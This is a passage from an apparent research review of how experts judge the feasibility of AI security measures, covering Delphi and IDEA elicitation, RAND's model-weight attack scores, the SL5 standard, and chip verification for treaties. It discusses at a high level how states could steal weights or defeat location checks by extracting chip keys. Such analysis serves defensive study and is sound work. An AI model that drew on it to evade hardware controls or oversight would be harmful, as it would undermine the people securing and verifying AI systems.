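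The pattern holds for all twenty projects whose scores appear in the paper. Of these twenty, the eleven with the smallest figures in the last column are also the eleven most cost-effective. Importance affected how those eleven ranked, but not which projects were among them.

A large figure could come from high effort or from many existing projects. If effort had been scored from 1 to 5, as importance was at first, confidential computing would need at least 340 existing projects of serious size. That is hard to believe, and Gekker and colleagues say that existing work had the least influence of the three factors, so the effort scale must have reached much higher values.

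The paper mentions the effort rubric but does not reproduce it, so it is unclear what those values measured. An effort score in the hundreds could stand for person-years, millions of dollars, or steps on a multiplicative scale like the one for importance. A government could not turn such a score into a budget, and a developer could not tell whether confidential computing scored badly because it is expensive, takes years, or requires several companies to cooperate.

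Gekker and colleagues also don't report the spread of the effort scores, so readers can't tell how far the seven scorers agreed. They do report the spread of the importance scores, in two forms, and explain why the wide scale makes it hard to interpret. Yet the effort scores did more than the importance scores to determine the cost-effectiveness ranking, and they came from half as many people. Effort estimates may also go out of date faster than judgments of importance.

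Another problem is that the formula counts everything each project would take to finish. A hub could start with one person or a small team choosing links. The tamper-proof hardware on the list is a sealed device that would store the weights and run the model. It would need a new kind of AI chip, a way to limit what the model's answers reveal about its weights, and a casing that could withstand tampering by a state's engineers. Gekker and colleagues cite estimates of 18 months to four years for the casing alone.

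Few readers could take on the whole device, but many could contribute to part of it. The same is true of confidential computing, where Gekker and colleagues suggest smaller jobs such as measuring performance on different chips or writing shared tools to check attestations. These jobs could be very good value even though the whole project scores 0.02. The $10 million question avoids this problem because it is about what a given sum would add, whatever the whole project costs.

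### Where the two studies agree

Confidential computing ranked joint seventh of 76 for importance in one study and fourth of 68 in the other. When the score included cost, it fell to 23rd in the first study and had the lowest cost-effectiveness of the twenty published projects in the second. The fall is much larger in the second study, as one would expect, because that study covers the full cost and the first covers only an initial part of it.

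According to Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities*, the most cost-effective projects are foundational ones, such as shared resources and assessment protocols, while many of the most important projects are among the hardest to carry out. O'Brien and colleagues likewise separated research that a modest grant could advance from security work that needs longer programmes and probably public money.

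The two studies used different panels and formulas, so their agreement is fairly good evidence that small grants will not be enough to build the strongest protections. The evidence would be stronger if the studies were fully independent, but O'Brien and colleagues cite RAND's work on model weights as an example of research in several of their security areas, and RAND researchers helped write the other study.

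Some apparent disagreements between the surveys come from wording. In the first survey, tamper-proofing covered seals and resistant casings that reveal or prevent physical interference, and it received a middling 3.57 for both importance and tractability. In the second study, tamper-proof hardware for weights meant the complete sealed device, which ranked among the ten most important projects and among the least cost-effective.

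Experts in both studies also favoured checking over building. Nine of the fifteen most promising areas in the first survey concern evaluating, detecting or monitoring dangers. In the second, protocols for assessing and auditing AI companies scored high on importance and had the second-highest cost-effectiveness, although they are missing from the printed list of the ten most cost-effective priorities. Specifications for red-teaming came just behind. Irregular sells both kinds of service, but it was not involved in the first survey, which found the same preference.

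It makes sense that a good test costs less than the protection it tests. But a funder who relied only on the combined scores could pay for excellent audits of model weights that remain poorly protected.

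## Do discussion and repeated rounds improve the judgments?

In Gekker and colleagues' study, a security resource hub ranked first for cost-effectiveness, apparently because one person gave it the top score for importance. In a Delphi study, that person would have seen the others' lower scores, the others would have read that person's reasons, and everyone could have revised their scores. There is little direct evidence that this process makes judgments about AI security more accurate, because few of those judgments have outcomes that anyone can check. The evidence from other fields is stronger and mostly favourable.

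### How the rounds work

In the Delphi method, which RAND developed during the Cold War, experts answer questions anonymously, receive feedback and revise their answers until the answers settle or the planned rounds run out. In an experiment that Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer published in 1963, specialists estimated how many atomic bombs an enemy would need to cut American munitions production by a set amount. The basic procedure has changed little since. Anonymity should make it easier for a junior engineer to contradict a famous professor.

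The IDEA protocol adds a conversation. Its name stands for "Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate", and Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, describe the steps:

1. Each expert studies the question, asks what it means if necessary, and privately gives a first estimate.
2. The experts see one another's estimates and discuss them with a facilitator.
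3. Each expert privately gives a second and final estimate.
4. The organisers combine the final estimates mathematically.

Nobody has to agree at the end. The discussion is there to clear up ambiguous wording, test arguments and share evidence.

When the answer is a quantity, such as the number of months a developer would need to build a security measure, the protocol uses a four-part question. Experts give the lowest plausible value, then the highest, then their best guess, and then how sure they are, from 50 to 100 per cent, that the truth lies between the lowest and highest values.

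Asking for the extremes before the best guess is meant to curb overconfidence. People who begin with a best guess tend to stay close to it, and starting with the extremes makes them think about how they could be wrong. The word "plausible" discourages useless ranges, such as zero to a thousand months. Experts also choose their own confidence level, which many find easier than fitting a range to a level someone else has set.

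The organisers then need to make the ranges comparable. Suppose an expert gives a best guess of 30 months and a range of 18 to 48 months, and is 60 per cent sure that the range contains the true answer. A common way to turn this into an 80 per cent range is to multiply the distance from the best guess to each end by 80/60. The lower distance grows from 12 months to 16 and the upper from 18 to 24, which gives a range of 14 to 54 months. This is a rule of thumb, and the expert might not agree with the result.

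For a single event, such as whether a measure will work by 2030, Hemming and colleagues drop the fourth part, because the expert's answer is already a probability and few people can say how confident they are in it.

### Giving better experts more weight

A plain average gives a careless expert the same weight as a careful one. In 1991 the mathematician Roger Cooke set out the classical model, which instead weights experts by their performance on test questions whose answers the organisers already know or will soon learn.

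For each test question, an expert gives three numbers. The true value should have a 5 per cent chance of falling below the first, a 50 per cent chance of falling below the second and a 95 per cent chance of falling below the third. The three numbers create four ranges, which over many questions should catch 5, 45, 45 and 5 per cent of the true values. Calibration is the match between such stated probabilities and what happens. To measure it, the organisers first calculate how far the expert's results are from the expected shares:

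> distance = sum over the four ranges of s × ln(s ÷ p)

Here *p* is the expected share of true values in a range and *s* is the share that fell in it. A range with no true values adds nothing to the distance. The organisers multiply the distance by twice the number of questions, then apply a standard statistical test (chi-squared, with three degrees of freedom). The resulting calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by luck.

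A second score, for information, is higher for narrower ranges. Each expert's weight is proportional to the product of the calibration and information scores, and anyone whose calibration score falls below a cut-off gets no weight.

Suppose Ada, Ben and Cleo each answer ten test questions. Ada gives wide ranges, Ben moderate ones and Cleo very narrow ones, so their information scores are 0.5, 1 and 2.

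| Expert | True values in each of the four ranges | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 0, 5, 5, 0 | 0.55 | 0.5 | 0.28 | 25% |
| Ben | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 1.0 | 0.83 | 75% |
| Cleo | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 2.0 | 0.004 | 0% |

Cleo sounds the most precise, but six of the ten true values fell in her two outer ranges, where a calibrated expert would expect one. With a cut-off of 0.05, she gets no weight. Suppose the three estimate the chance that a sealed casing for AI chips would survive an attack by a state laboratory, and answer 20, 10 and 60 per cent. The plain average is 30 per cent. The weighted average is 0.25 × 20 + 0.75 × 10, or 12.5 per cent.

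With only ten questions, the method in this example is good at identifying one badly overconfident expert but doesn't reliably rank the two decent ones. If both of the values in Ben's outer ranges had been lower than he expected, instead of one lower and one higher, his calibration score would have been 0.30 and his weight 52 per cent. The combined estimate would still have been only about 15 per cent, because leaving out Cleo accounts for most of the change.

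For AI security, the harder problem is finding suitable test questions. Organisers could ask how much throughput the next generation of chips will lose under confidential computing, since the answers can soon be checked against benchmarks. But someone who predicts benchmark results well may not know whether a foreign intelligence service could open the casing.

### When researchers could check the answers

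In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues tested the protocol on 14 questions about future conditions on Australia's Great Barrier Reef. They randomly assigned 76 people with varying expertise to eight groups, collected estimates remotely, and scored them once the true values were known. The groups' pooled estimates were almost always better than individuals' estimates. Both individual and group judgments improved in a second round after discussion, partly because the discussion had shown that participants interpreted the questions differently.

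The first of these findings supports averaging, and only the second supports discussion. This matters to anyone with a small budget, because averaging costs almost nothing, while a second round can take weeks.

In an earlier review of experiments, *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool*, Rowe and Wright (1999) similarly found that Delphi groups generally did better than both a plain average of separate answers and ordinary group discussion. They found no consistent advantage over other structured methods. They also warned that the experiments' methods varied widely and that many had used students answering general-knowledge questions.

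The evidence on weighting is more disputed. The reef study cites a review of 73 expert studies in which performance weights improved group judgments. Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's Classical Method*, questioned whether the advantage over equal weights holds on questions that were not used to set the weights. This is the right test because the questions a panel is convened to answer are always new.

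It is unclear how much of this applies to AI security. Reef scientists monitor the reef regularly, so the participants could draw on past measurements and learn from people who knew them. SL5 systems have no such track record. Discussion can't supply evidence that nobody in the group has, but it can reveal that two experts had different attackers in mind, which would have helped in several of the surveys described above.

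### Two groups that moved apart

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, tried the IDEA protocol in a two-hour online workshop. Cybersecurity experts estimated how likely a cybercrime group would be to develop and deploy malware successfully with an AI model's help. They started from professional forecasters' figure of a 25 per cent chance without AI.

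The team described the model's ability using Cybench, a benchmark of hacking exercises that records how long the fastest human team took on each one. The experts considered five exercises in turn, each time assuming that the exercise was the hardest one the model could solve. They had seven and a half minutes to read about an exercise and enter an estimate in a shared spreadsheet, five minutes to discuss it, and two and a half to revise. They gave a single number each time, without the lowest and highest values that IDEA normally includes.

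The experts worked in two groups so that everyone could speak. Two people left after the first hour, and the researchers discarded the answers of two others who had misread the question. The last three exercises therefore have answers from only three people in Group A and two in Group B. The table shows each group's average before and after discussion, calculated from the individual answers that Murray and colleagues published.

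| Fastest human time for the exercise | Group A, first | Group A, final | Group B, first | Group B, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 30.0% | 28.3% | 41.8% | 27.0% |
| 42 minutes | 43.0% | 41.5% | 27.4% | 27.7% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 40.0% | 39.0% | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 51.7% | 58.3% | 33.5% | 33.0% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 70.0% | 71.7% | 37.5% | 38.0% |

The experts changed 19 of their 29 answers, but 12 of those changes were three percentage points or less. Whenever members of a group disagreed at first, their answers were closer together after the discussion. However, the gap between the two groups grew from 18 points to 25 on the fourth exercise and stayed above 30 on the fifth.

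Each group had settled on its own argument. Group A thought many crime groups have limited skills, so a model that could solve hard technical problems would help them a lot. Group B thought the exercises were tidy, isolated puzzles, while real malware has to deal with many connected problems at once. In the final answers for the hardest exercise, three people gave 70 or 75 per cent and two gave 38, so the average of 58 does not represent anyone's view.

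Murray and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses in the design. Because the exercises got steadily harder, some participants felt inclined to raise their estimate each time. Others asked how strong the victim's defences were, or whether the model could solve the exercise reliably or only once.

Their later work addressed some of these problems. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, count a model as able to solve a task if it succeeds more than nine times in ten. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, then ran a two-round study of a ransomware scenario. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached took part. This time the experts answered the four-part question in their own time, and people with strong forecasting records led the discussion between rounds.

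The experts' confidence varied widely. They disagreed more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and their disagreement grew as the AI tasks became harder. That is a bad sign for panels on the strongest security measures, where experts have the least experience.

The team also tested one of the experts who reviewed its baseline estimates, which assume attackers have no AI. They falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent him, along with the reasons given for them, and he objected to all three. The test shows that he read critically and could spot a planted error, but it does not show whether his own estimates would have been accurate.

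This kind of care takes a lot of work. The ransomware scenario required 50 sets of estimates from each expert, and the team says a single risk model can take up to a month of part-time work. The workload helps explain the interest in panels simulated by language models, such as the one in *Scalable Delphi* (2026).

### From 18 risks to five

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a far larger Delphi, with 272 experts and three rounds between September and November 2025. It covered 24 risks, from discrimination to AI-enabled weapons. For each risk within their expertise, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that the risk might cause over the next five years. The highest level, "catastrophic", could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

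They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments add no new AI-specific safeguards. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they "make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to address risks from AI".

Under business as usual, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. With pragmatic mitigations, five stayed above 10 per cent: dangerous AI capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power. The average estimate for weapons and cyberattacks fell from 21 to 12 per cent.

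The fall from 18 to five risks above 10 per cent depends heavily on the choice of cutoff. With mitigations, all 24 averages were above 5 per cent and the highest was 12 per cent, so a cutoff of 5 per cent would have left every risk above it and a cutoff of 13 per cent none. Saeri and colleagues call 10 per cent a reference level for comparison, not an objective threshold.

Of the 272 experts, 214 (79 per cent) completed all three rounds. Between rounds they saw charts of the group's answers, other experts' anonymous comments and summaries of those comments. AI wrote at least some of the summaries. Saeri and colleagues give no figures for how much the answers changed between rounds, although they have made the data public.

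Such figures would be hard to interpret anyway. To save time, the form in later rounds already contained each expert's earlier answers, so someone who reconsidered an answer and kept it looks the same as someone who clicked past it. If the 58 people who did not finish disagreed with the group more often than those who stayed, the final panel would also look more united than the original one.

The experts also rated how vulnerable various groups were to each risk, and who was responsible for dealing with it. Saeri and colleagues counted these ratings as a consensus if at least 90 per cent of answers were within one point of the median and more than 60 per cent were equal to it. (Their supplement gives the second threshold as 50 per cent.) The panel reached consensus on 81 per cent of the ratings with a median of "extremely vulnerable", but on only 14 per cent of those with a median of "moderately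 vulnerable".

The rule itself probably explains part of that difference. If the median is the highest score on the scale, at least half the answers must be that score, but if the median is in the middle of the scale, fewer than half the answers may match it.

### What "pragmatic mitigations" leaves out

Saeri and colleagues kept the mitigation scenario short because they worried that a specific figure, such as a percentage of GDP, would anchor the answers. They accept that different experts may have imagined different policies. One expert might have pictured well-protected model weights and little outside testing, another the reverse, and both could have put the remaining risk of a catastrophic cyberattack at 12 per cent.

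The word "pragmatic" also hides any disagreement about feasibility, because the experts' answers don't show what they assumed was feasible. An expert who thinks a developer could reach SL5 in five years might include it in the package, while one who thinks this is impossible would leave it out.

Average severity fell for all 24 risks by similar amounts, between 0.36 and 0.53 points on the five-point scale. Since the risks range from toxic content to cyberattacks, this looks more like a general belief that effort helps than judgments about particular safeguards. One of the largest falls was for competitive dynamics, the danger that developers or states will race to deploy unsafe systems. Its estimated chance of catastrophe fell from about 17 to 7 per cent, though it is hard to think of a security measure that would reduce the risk that much.

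The drop from 18 risks to five is therefore evidence that experts expect some unspecified combination of measures to help. It doesn't show whether hardware output caps or confidential computing would work. Saeri and colleagues say they did not ask about the feasibility or effectiveness of mitigations, and they suggest a separate Delphi study on those questions.

### Learning or conformity?

Experts' answers usually move closer together over the rounds of a Delphi study. Saeri and colleagues argue that rounds remove artificial disagreement, which arises when people misunderstand a definition or haven't thought a question through, and that anonymity reduces the pressure to conform. Critics have long suspected that much of the agreement is conformity. In *Delphi Assessment* (1974), a critique published by RAND itself, Sackman objected to treating agreement as a sign that the answers were sound.

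*How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) supports the critics. The researchers asked 144 students the same factual questions several times. When students saw other people's estimates, their own became more similar and they grew more confident, but the group as a whole became no more accurate. The students exchanged only numbers, so the result is a stronger objection to a Delphi that shares only an average than to one in which experts read and question one another's reasons.

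The answers from the malware workshop could be evidence for or against discussion. One expert in Group B first answered 75 per cent for the easiest exercise, saw that two colleagues had answered about 25, and changed to 30. The expert gave no reason, and may have misread the question at first or given in to the others. At the fifth exercise, another member of Group B explained that the discussion had shifted the question from whether the task was hard to "is this challenge representative of a real network environment".

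The second case is learning in the sense that an argument changed how someone thought, but that argument happened to prevail in Group B. Group A saw the same material and ended up more than 30 points higher on the hardest exercise, so at least one group must have converged on a wrong answer. The comment also shows that the later "first" estimates were no longer independent, since each came after the discussion of the previous exercise.

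Convergence within one panel is weak evidence that the panel is right. Two panels that had no contact and reached the same answer for similar reasons would be stronger evidence. Even then, the agreement would show only what experts believe, not whether a countermeasure works.

### A Delphi on one security measure

Hardware output caps would make a good subject, because the experts RAND interviewed disagreed about them so sharply. A first-round questionnaire might read:

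> A leading AI developer decides today to install hardware that limits how much data can leave the servers holding its model weights. The limit must stop anyone from taking more than 5 per cent of a model in a year, even if they compress it first. Money and legal permission are no obstacle. First, how many months will pass before the hardware is running on all of those servers? Give the lowest plausible number, the highest plausible number and your best guess, and say how sure you are, from 50 to 100 per cent, that the true number lies between the lowest and the highest. If you think it will take more than ten years, say so instead and explain why. Second, once the hardware is running, what is the chance that a team with the skills and resources of a leading state, which knows the design and has six months, fails to get past the limit over the network? Give the lowest plausible chance, the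 highest plausible chance and your best guess. Third, by what percentage would the limit reduce the number of legitimate requests the servers can handle? Answer in the same four parts as the first question. Finally, what is the main reason for each answer, and what evidence would change your mind?

The second question has three parts because it concerns a single event. The third separates side effects from effectiveness, since an expert can expect the caps to disrupt legitimate work and still think they would stop a thief.

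The organisers could divide the panel into two groups that discuss their answers separately, then give each group the other's reasons before the final round. In the malware workshop, Group A would then have seen Group B's point about messy real systems. The final form should be blank, so that keeping an answer takes as much effort as changing it. Anyone who changes an answer should say whether they had misread the question, learned something new or trusted the others more. The organisers should publish the answers and reasons from both rounds, including the first-round answers of people who left.

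## How is feasibility judged when few people know the technology?

A Delphi study with two separate groups needs enough experts to fill both. But the people who know how to stop a leading state's spies, or how to build a chip that reports what its owner does with it, may number only in the dozens, and some of them cannot speak freely. Researchers in these areas mostly rely on interviews and workshops, or rate the measures themselves after reading the literature. Their studies usually give better reasons than surveys do, but it is often hard to tell how many experts agree with a given judgment.

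### Scoring the attacks first

RAND's 2024 study of model weight security estimated how feasible 38 kinds of attack, from cracking passwords to bribing staff and seizing a site by military force, were for each of five categories of attacker, which makes 190 scores. The weakest category is roughly one person with some expertise, several days and up to $1,000. The strongest is roughly 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with up to $1 billion.

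The experts scored feasibility from 1 (low) to 5 (high). To make sure they all answered the same question, RAND defined the score as the chance that a single operation would succeed against an average technology company with only basic, widely available security. If the attack targeted a particular defence, such as hardened hardware, the experts had to assume that the company had it. An attack counted as successful if it brought the thief closer to the weights, even if stealing them required other attacks.

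This is more precise than any of the survey questions described above, but a score still combines judgments about whether the weakness exists, whether the attacker could exploit it, and whether the attacker would be willing to, given the costs and risks. A leading state's army could presumably seize a data centre, so a low score for military takeover would reflect restraint more than inability, and that restraint could disappear in a crisis.

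RAND also warned that the chance of at least one success rises with the number of attempts. For example, if each attempt had a 5 per cent chance of success, 20 independent attempts would have a 64 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

RAND described the published scores as a conceptual "center of mass" of expert opinion. They are not true averages, because some experts gave ranges or comments instead of numbers. The researchers also overruled anyone who called an attack infeasible for a given type of attacker when there was evidence that such attackers had already carried it out. That was sensible, but it means the scores partly reflect the researchers' own judgment.

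Most experts commented on only a minority of the attacks, and RAND encouraged them to focus on draft scores they thought were wrong. If each of the 32 experts had commented on five attacks, each attack would have received about four comments on average. An unchallenged score could therefore mean that everyone agreed with it or that nobody knew enough to object.

These scores helped determine which defences a company needs. RAND assigned each defence against an attack to the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1 for that attack. Eight kinds of attack scored 1 for amateurs, professional hackers and criminal groups but higher for states, so a company worried only about criminals could leave out defences against those eight.

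The difference between 1 and 2 therefore matters more than the difference between 4 and 5. If three experts scored an attack 1, 1 and 2, the average would round to 1, and the benchmark for that level would need no specific defence against it. If the scores were 1, 2 and 2, the average would round to 2 and the benchmark would include the defence. RAND adjusted the lists over several rounds of consultation rather than applying the rule mechanically.

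The experts mostly agreed about digital break-ins and weaker attackers, but disagreed much more about physical access, supply chains, human spies and what states can do. They were divided, for example, over side-channel attacks, which recover secrets from signals such as a machine's power use or radio emissions, and over access to large stocks of software flaws that the makers don't know about. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every kind of attacker, while others claimed that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

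### A method that is easier to count

RAND consulted 20 experts for its 2026 study of algorithmic insights, the know-how behind AI models. Half took part at a workshop in San Francisco and half in their own time. The participants completed a structured assessment before the workshop. They answered yes or no to whether each attack was feasible and whether a defender could mitigate it. RAND combined the answers, converted them to a five-point scale, and calculated "gap scores" that compared the attackers' abilities with the strength of the defences. It used these scores to find security levels that were too weak or too strong.

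Another team could repeat this procedure more easily than it could find a "center of mass". However, a score built from yes-or-no answers measures how many experts said yes, not how feasible they thought the attack was. If 10 of 20 experts call an attack feasible and the other 10 call it infeasible, it would presumably get a middling score, even though none of them thinks it is moderately feasible.

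The experts disagreed partly along professional lines. Some with a background in traditional cybersecurity doubted that soundproofing and rooms shielded against electronic eavesdropping were necessary or worth the cost. Those from the intelligence community mostly considered these measures essential for defending against states. The intelligence experts may have known of attacks the others had never seen, or been used to employers who care less about cost. In either case, a panel with more former intelligence officers would probably have recommended more shielding.

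Experts also disagreed about measures that would slow down research, but RAND found that they differed mainly in their priorities. Neither side generally denied that strong security was needed or that it would slow research. Interviewers can discover this by asking experts for their reasons.

### From judgments to requirements

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is an attempt to turn expert judgments about the highest security level (SL5) into instructions a company could follow. The SL5 Task Force brought together about 100 technical participants, including security engineers from AI developers, government specialists and data centre providers. Five working groups drafted and tested the requirements, and a separate group of senior executives advised on strategy. The first draft focuses on steps that take years, such as building facilities and influencing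 chip design, because the task force wants developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

Thiergart and colleagues started from a catalogue of security controls that the US government already uses, and added guidance for SL5. For example, one control requires two people to approve certain actions, but lets each organisation choose the actions. Under the SL5 guidance, developers should emphasise operations involving protected models or their encryption keys. For operations on the weights, one of the two people must also hold the highest of five internal clearance levels.

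The draft requires a physical limit on how much data can leave each "weight enclave", the isolated part of the network where systems can use the weights directly. Such output caps had divided RAND's experts in 2024. Anyone who needs to move more data has to carry it on encrypted storage devices. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this could make it infeasible to train one model across several distant sites, and they ask for creative solutions.

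The draft commits developers to a cap but lists its size as an open question, which leaves the cap's effectiveness and side effects largely undecided. The cap may be too loose to stop a thief or so tight that it stops legitimate work, so the experts' dispute is hard to settle without a number.

Unlike RAND's SL5 list, the draft includes a measure that needs novel research: screening outside data for material designed to corrupt or manipulate AI systems. Thiergart and colleagues say that reliable detection is an open research problem and that the best available methods are not good enough against sophisticated attackers. The draft therefore requires developers to isolate incoming data, screen it as well as they can, and invest in better methods. Including such a measure is reasonable in a standard that aims to get slow work started early, but it means that a measure's appearance in the standard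 does not show that experts think it will work.

The document does not report how many participants supported each requirement, and it says that being named as a contributor does not imply endorsement of everything in it. At least three of the named contributors (Jason Clinton of Anthropic, Vijay Bolina, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Phil Venables, formerly of Google Cloud) had also advised RAND on its 2024 study. Some overlap is hard to avoid in a field this small, but it means the two documents are not independent evidence.

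### When the chip's owner is the suspect

Some hardware would protect other people from an AI developer. For example, if governments agreed to limit the development of dangerous AI, chips that report their location or what they are computing could help each government check that the others were complying. But the government being checked would own the chips and could take them apart in its own laboratory.

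For *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) reviewed the literature, talked to experts and made their own feasibility estimates. On their scale, "high" means no major technical hurdle, and "medium" means fewer than 200 experts would need about a year. They assume strong political will and cheating by well-resourced states. They call their estimates rough and have low confidence in them.

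Defining feasibility by the amount of work lets readers check whether there are enough qualified people to do it. A project at the top of the "medium" range would take 200 person-years. If only 50 people were qualified, they would need four years, even if they worked on nothing else and could divide the work perfectly.

The assumption about political will matters just as much. Scher and Thiergart write that inspectors could start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras immediately. The technology would allow this, but the main obstacle is getting governments to let foreign inspectors in. They are less optimistic about chips that prove their own location, which would have to be newly made or fitted with an extra processor, and would probably need better protection against tampering.

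Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) drew on 18 expert interviews, the literature and their own analysis for *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They describe six ways for states to check compliance, including security features built into AI chips. Such features could give the clearest view of what a chip is doing, but they also pose "unsolved technical problems and severe security challenges", such as suppliers that one side does not trust. A state would need to be able to scan a finished chip and confirm that it matches the agreed design and has no backdoor. Insecure chips already in use might have to be replaced.

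Baker and colleagues found a plausible way around every obstacle they identified. Yet they expect that states could probably evade both the features built into chips and the monitoring devices attached to them until research and infrastructure advance substantially. Whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff would need much less preparation, though it is unclear how well they would work. These assessments are the researchers' synthesis, not a vote among the 18 interviewees.

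In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 mechanisms without a panel, using four grades adapted from technology readiness levels. Engineers commonly use these levels to describe how close an invention is to use.

| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Production systems or working prototypes exist |
| Near-term | Needs engineering but no fundamental research |
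| Requires R&D | Plausible, but no working prototype exists |
| Speculative | A concept without a clear way to build it |

Where published sources disagreed, Ansari chose the more cautious grade. Nine of the 20 mechanisms have at least one version that can be deployed now. These include cloud companies' billing records, on-site inspections and export controls, none of which needs a new kind of chip, but chips that count their own calculations or stop working without a valid licence still require research and development.

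A single author can easily split an item that is too broad. Ansari gave nine mechanisms two grades each, usually because one version was closer to use than another. Respondents to Uuk and colleagues' survey could not split "advanced information security" in this way.

But an author who relies on published papers can also fall behind the technology. In April 2026, Ansari's discussion of confidential computing focused on NVIDIA's H100 chip and described support for work spread across several chips as planned for the next generation. A month earlier, Thiergart and colleagues had already described security gaps in that generation, Blackwell. Interviewing one chip engineer could have brought the discussion up to date. Ansari acknowledges that the ratings are a personal assessment and that formal expert elicitation might have been a better basis.

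### Can a chip prove where it is?

Location checks would help enforce export controls and treaties. In the simplest version, a server at a known place sends the chip a random message, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,500 kilometres away. A slow connection can make the chip seem farther away than it is, but not closer. Ansari cites an estimate by Brass and Aarne that the system would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years.

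The studies reach different verdicts on this idea and on the chip security it depends on.

| Study | What it judged | Main attacker | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ansari | Timing replies, using software | Several types | Near-term |
| Ansari | Location checks built into hardware that strongly resists tampering | Several types | Requires R&D |
| Scher and Thiergart | Chips that prove their location remotely | States | Probably needs better chip security |
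| Baker and colleagues | Built-in features that verify how a chip is used | States | Unsolved technical problems |

Most of the difference comes from which attacker each study considered. The timing test shows that a device holding the secret key is near the server. If the chip's owner extracts the key and puts it in an ordinary computer there, the chip itself could be on another continent. Scher and Thiergart call the protection of this key the main security issue. A company that smuggles chips might not be able to extract it, but a state with a specialist laboratory might. Both ratings can therefore be right, with "near-term" applying to the smuggler and "needs better chip security" to the state.

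The definitions differ too. Baker and colleagues wanted to know which models, data and code a chip had used, which is much harder than finding out which country it is in. The dates explain less, because Ansari's paper is more than a year newer than Scher and Thiergart's but both rely on Brass and Aarne's work. The "near-term" rating therefore does not reflect a later breakthrough.

Ansari argues for a lower standard of protection as well. Even a state would struggle to open and alter thousands of chips one by one, so it may be enough for tampering to leave traces that inspectors can find. This is a good argument if every chip has its own key and a cheat would need thousands of chips. Ansari considers a hidden flaw introduced during design or manufacture more serious than tampering with individual chips, since it could affect a whole production run. Baker and colleagues' concern about untrusted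 suppliers points to the same danger.

But someone has to look for the traces of tampering. Scher and Thiergart say one attraction of remote location checks is that nobody needs physical access to the chips, and the system loses part of that advantage if it relies on inspectors.

Tamper resistance is an easier problem for the SL5 Standard than for treaty verification, because the chip's owner wants the protection to work. Thiergart and colleagues note that makers of commercial AI chips do not design them to withstand physical attack, and they require better protection in the weight enclaves. Until there are chips that can withstand such attacks, a developer can post guards and lock the racks, but a treaty inspector cannot rely on the inspected party's guards. A RAND report on hardware mechanisms, which Ansari quotes, similarly concluded that the mechanisms needed more research before they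 could stay secure in an adversary's possession.

Scher and Thiergart likewise disagree with Ansari about limits on the connections between chips because they assess different versions of the measure. Slow connections would make it hard to combine many chips for a large training run. Scher and Thiergart consider these limits especially promising and think minor changes to existing technology would probably be enough, assuming that inspectors have physical access and can monitor the equipment. Ansari calls limits built into the chips "speculative" but rates external limits on the size of a cluster as near-term.

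### What interviews gain and lose

A survey respondent could have ticked "feasible" for location checks without saying whether the owner might extract the key, but an interviewer can ask about this. Interviews can also add to the list of questions. In its 2026 study, RAND identified six kinds of attack specific to algorithmic insights after experts called for defences that had no counterpart in the 2024 study. These attacks included former employees taking knowledge with them and outsiders drawing it out in conversation. A survey with a fixed list taken from the 2024 study would have missed them.

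The lack of counts is a serious weakness, though. Someone deciding whether to pay for a shielded building needs to know whether two experts or twenty thought it necessary, and whether the others disagreed or had no opinion. The "center of mass" scores don't show this. They also make change hard to measure. If a new team interviewed different people and gave an attack a higher score than RAND did in 2024, attackers might have improved, or the team might have weighed the comments differently.

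Workshops also lack the anonymity of a Delphi study. Anonymity matters more in a small field, where a participant's future employer may be in the room. Collecting written answers before the meeting, as in RAND's 2026 study, solves part of the problem.

Researchers could keep the depth of interviews and still publish, for each score, how many people commented, the lowest and highest answers, and the reasons for both. With about four comments per attack, this would take only a few lines. But in a very small field, a detailed opinion about side-channel attacks can identify its author even without a name. For the most sensitive subjects, researchers may have to publish the range and the number of comments but give the reasons only in general terms.

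## Who is asked, and who is missing?

The results of every survey and workshop described so far depend on who was invited and who replied. RAND's experts, for example, disagreed about shielded rooms, and the split was partly by profession.

### How researchers find their experts

Researchers choose participants for their expertise, which is called purposive sampling. They can't sample at random because nobody has a list of everyone who understands the security of AI chips.

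A sensible first step is to list the fields that a measure affects. A cap on the data leaving a server, for example, concerns network engineers, people who run models for customers, and people who know how spies steal data. Researchers then look for names in each field. O'Brien and colleagues invited people who were first authors on key papers in each of their 105 research areas, along with some co-authors. Invitations based on published work can miss someone who has spent ten years defending a cloud company's servers but has never published anything.

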